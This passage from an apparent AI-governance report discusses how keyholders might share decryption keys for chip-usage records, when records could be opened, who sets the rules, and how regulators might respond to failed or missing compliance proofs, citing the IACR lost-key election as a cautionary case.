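Requiring every keyholder's share can backfire if one is lost. According to Schneier on Security's *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key*, the International Association for Cryptologic Research had to cancel the result of an online election in 2025 because one of three trustees lost his part of the key. Counting the votes required all three parts, so that no two trustees could collude. According to heise online's *WTF*, collusion had seemed a much greater risk than locking themselves out, even to professional cryptographers. The association then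 changed its rule to require only two of the three parts, as Slashdot's *Cryptographers Cancel Election Results After Losing Decryption Key* (2025) reports.

The five keyholders in the example regime face the same choice. The table uses an assumed 5% chance that each keyholder cannot supply its share, independently of the others.

| Shares needed to open | Lost shares the regime can tolerate | Refusals that block opening | Chance that too few shares are available | Can the foreign government and both rivals open the record alone? |
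|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 3 | 0.1% | Yes |
| 4 | 1 | 2 | 2% | No |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 23% | No |

If three shares are enough to open the record, deadlock is unlikely, but the three keyholders who would gain most from the developer's secrets could open it together. If four are required, those three would also need the home government or the independent body. This protects the developer better, but any two keyholders could then keep the record closed, so a home government involved in the takeover would need only one ally to conceal the evidence.

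Two locks would work better than a simple count. The first would require three of the five shares, and the second would require a share from either the home government or the independent body. Nine of the ten possible groups of three keyholders could open the record, the exception being the foreign government and the two rivals. To keep the record closed, the home government would need either the independent body or two other keyholders to refuse as well.

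The keyholders could also open the record for an examiner instead of reading it themselves. This would settle the case of the faulty meter without revealing anything to the rivals.

### A stated cause or a fixed delay

Causes for opening the usage data might include a failed proof, a mismatch in the number of chips or a credible report from an employee. The agreement should list these causes beforehand and require the keyholders to tell the developer which one applies. The developer could then ask the independent panel to block an unjustified opening.

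The encryption can't enforce these conditions. Keyholders with enough shares can open a record whether or not the stated cause is true, and if they combine their shares in secret, they won't leave a trace. Keeping the encrypted record at the developer's site would make a secret opening harder, but the developer could then destroy the record. A second copy with the independent body would guard against that. The keyholders could hold a hash of the record so nobody could alter either copy unnoticed.

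Opening records after a fixed delay removes the need to prove a cause. For example, an examiner might open every record after two years. A developer that lied would know that the truth would eventually come out, which could deter a company that expected to still be in business. It would hardly deter executives planning a takeover, because they would expect to be in control by then.

Delayed opening also conflicts with another safeguard, deleting data quickly. Baker and colleagues suggest keeping sensitive training and usage data for only a short time, perhaps days, if checks find no discrepancies. The two could coexist if the meter deleted its detailed power readings within days but kept encrypted daily counts for two years. Investigators could still check for a large hidden run, but they would have much less evidence of what sort of computing it was.

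### Who should set the rules

If the keyholders could change the rules, three of them could vote to lower the number of shares required and open every record. The power to change the rules should therefore be separate from the power to vote on runs. The obvious rule-maker is a legislature for a national regime and the states that sign the treaty for an international one. Developers should be able to comment on the rules but not vote on them.

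Aarne and Petrie examine how states might approve changes to the rules built into flexHEG chips. If every major state has to agree, none can impose its own political aims, but the state most willing to take risks can block any new safety rule. If a large majority is enough, the states can act faster, but they could also act together against one member, for example by slowing down a type of chip that mainly one country uses or forcing the leading country to share its technology.

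The states also need a way to keep the rules in force when they disagree. In Aarne and Petrie's basic plan, each set of rules expires after, say, three months, so that everyone must install the latest version. If a single state could prevent renewal, it could demand concessions by threatening to shut down everyone's chips. A state that had secretly found a way around the restrictions on its own chips could even disable everyone else's by refusing to sign. Aarne and Petrie would therefore require unanimity for new rules but let a smaller number of states, such as a majority, extend the existing ones.

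The same division would suit confidentiality rules. Giving keyholders access to more information should require every state's agreement, because disclosure can't be undone. A majority should be enough to keep the current rules in force.

### When a proof fails or never arrives

A failed proof shows only that the developer has not proved its claim. The run may have been too large, but the cause could also be a software bug or a broken meter. A missing proof is even less informative, since the cause could be anything from a power cut to a deliberate refusal. Baker and colleagues suggest making refusal to cooperate itself a violation, so that the keyholders can respond without showing what the developer was hiding.

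They list several responses to ambiguous evidence, in order of severity:

1. The inspecting side asks for clarification. Arms-control treaties have often relied on a permanent commission of experts to deal with such questions.
2. It investigates the suspicious site or activity more closely, for example by checking a larger random sample.
3. It uses more intrusive methods. A test might reveal more than a yes or no, although even a few kilobytes could be enough to leak an algorithm. The developer's own employees could check its declarations before any outsider read them.
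4. In an extreme case, it demands that the developer switch off some or all of its clusters during the investigation.
5. It imposes part of a penalty, so that a developer can't get away with a series of small, doubtful violations.

In the example regime, it would make sense to pause large runs before using the most intrusive methods. The cluster takes only 29 days to reach the threshold, so a hidden run could finish during the investigation. A pause is also reversible, unlike disclosure. At $2 million a day, a ten-day pause would cost the developer about $20 million, which may be less than the value of a training method that took years to develop.

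The pause could happen without a vote. Petrie and Aarne suggest that a chip could get a new licence only after auditors had received evidence that it had followed the rules. A developer that sent no evidence would soon lose the use of its chips. The keyholders wouldn't have to agree on why the evidence was missing, and the developer couldn't gain time by arguing about it.

Stopping every chip would also cut off the developer's customers, which would be far too harsh a penalty for a broken meter. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues propose letting chips revert to a minimal set of rules that limits only cluster size. The developer could then keep serving customers from small groups of chips while its large runs were on hold.

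A rival might still raise false suspicions to cause a pause. The agreement could require the keyholders to compensate a developer cleared by an investigation, with the accuser paying the largest share. The amount would have to be high enough to discourage abuse without deterring keyholders from raising real doubts.
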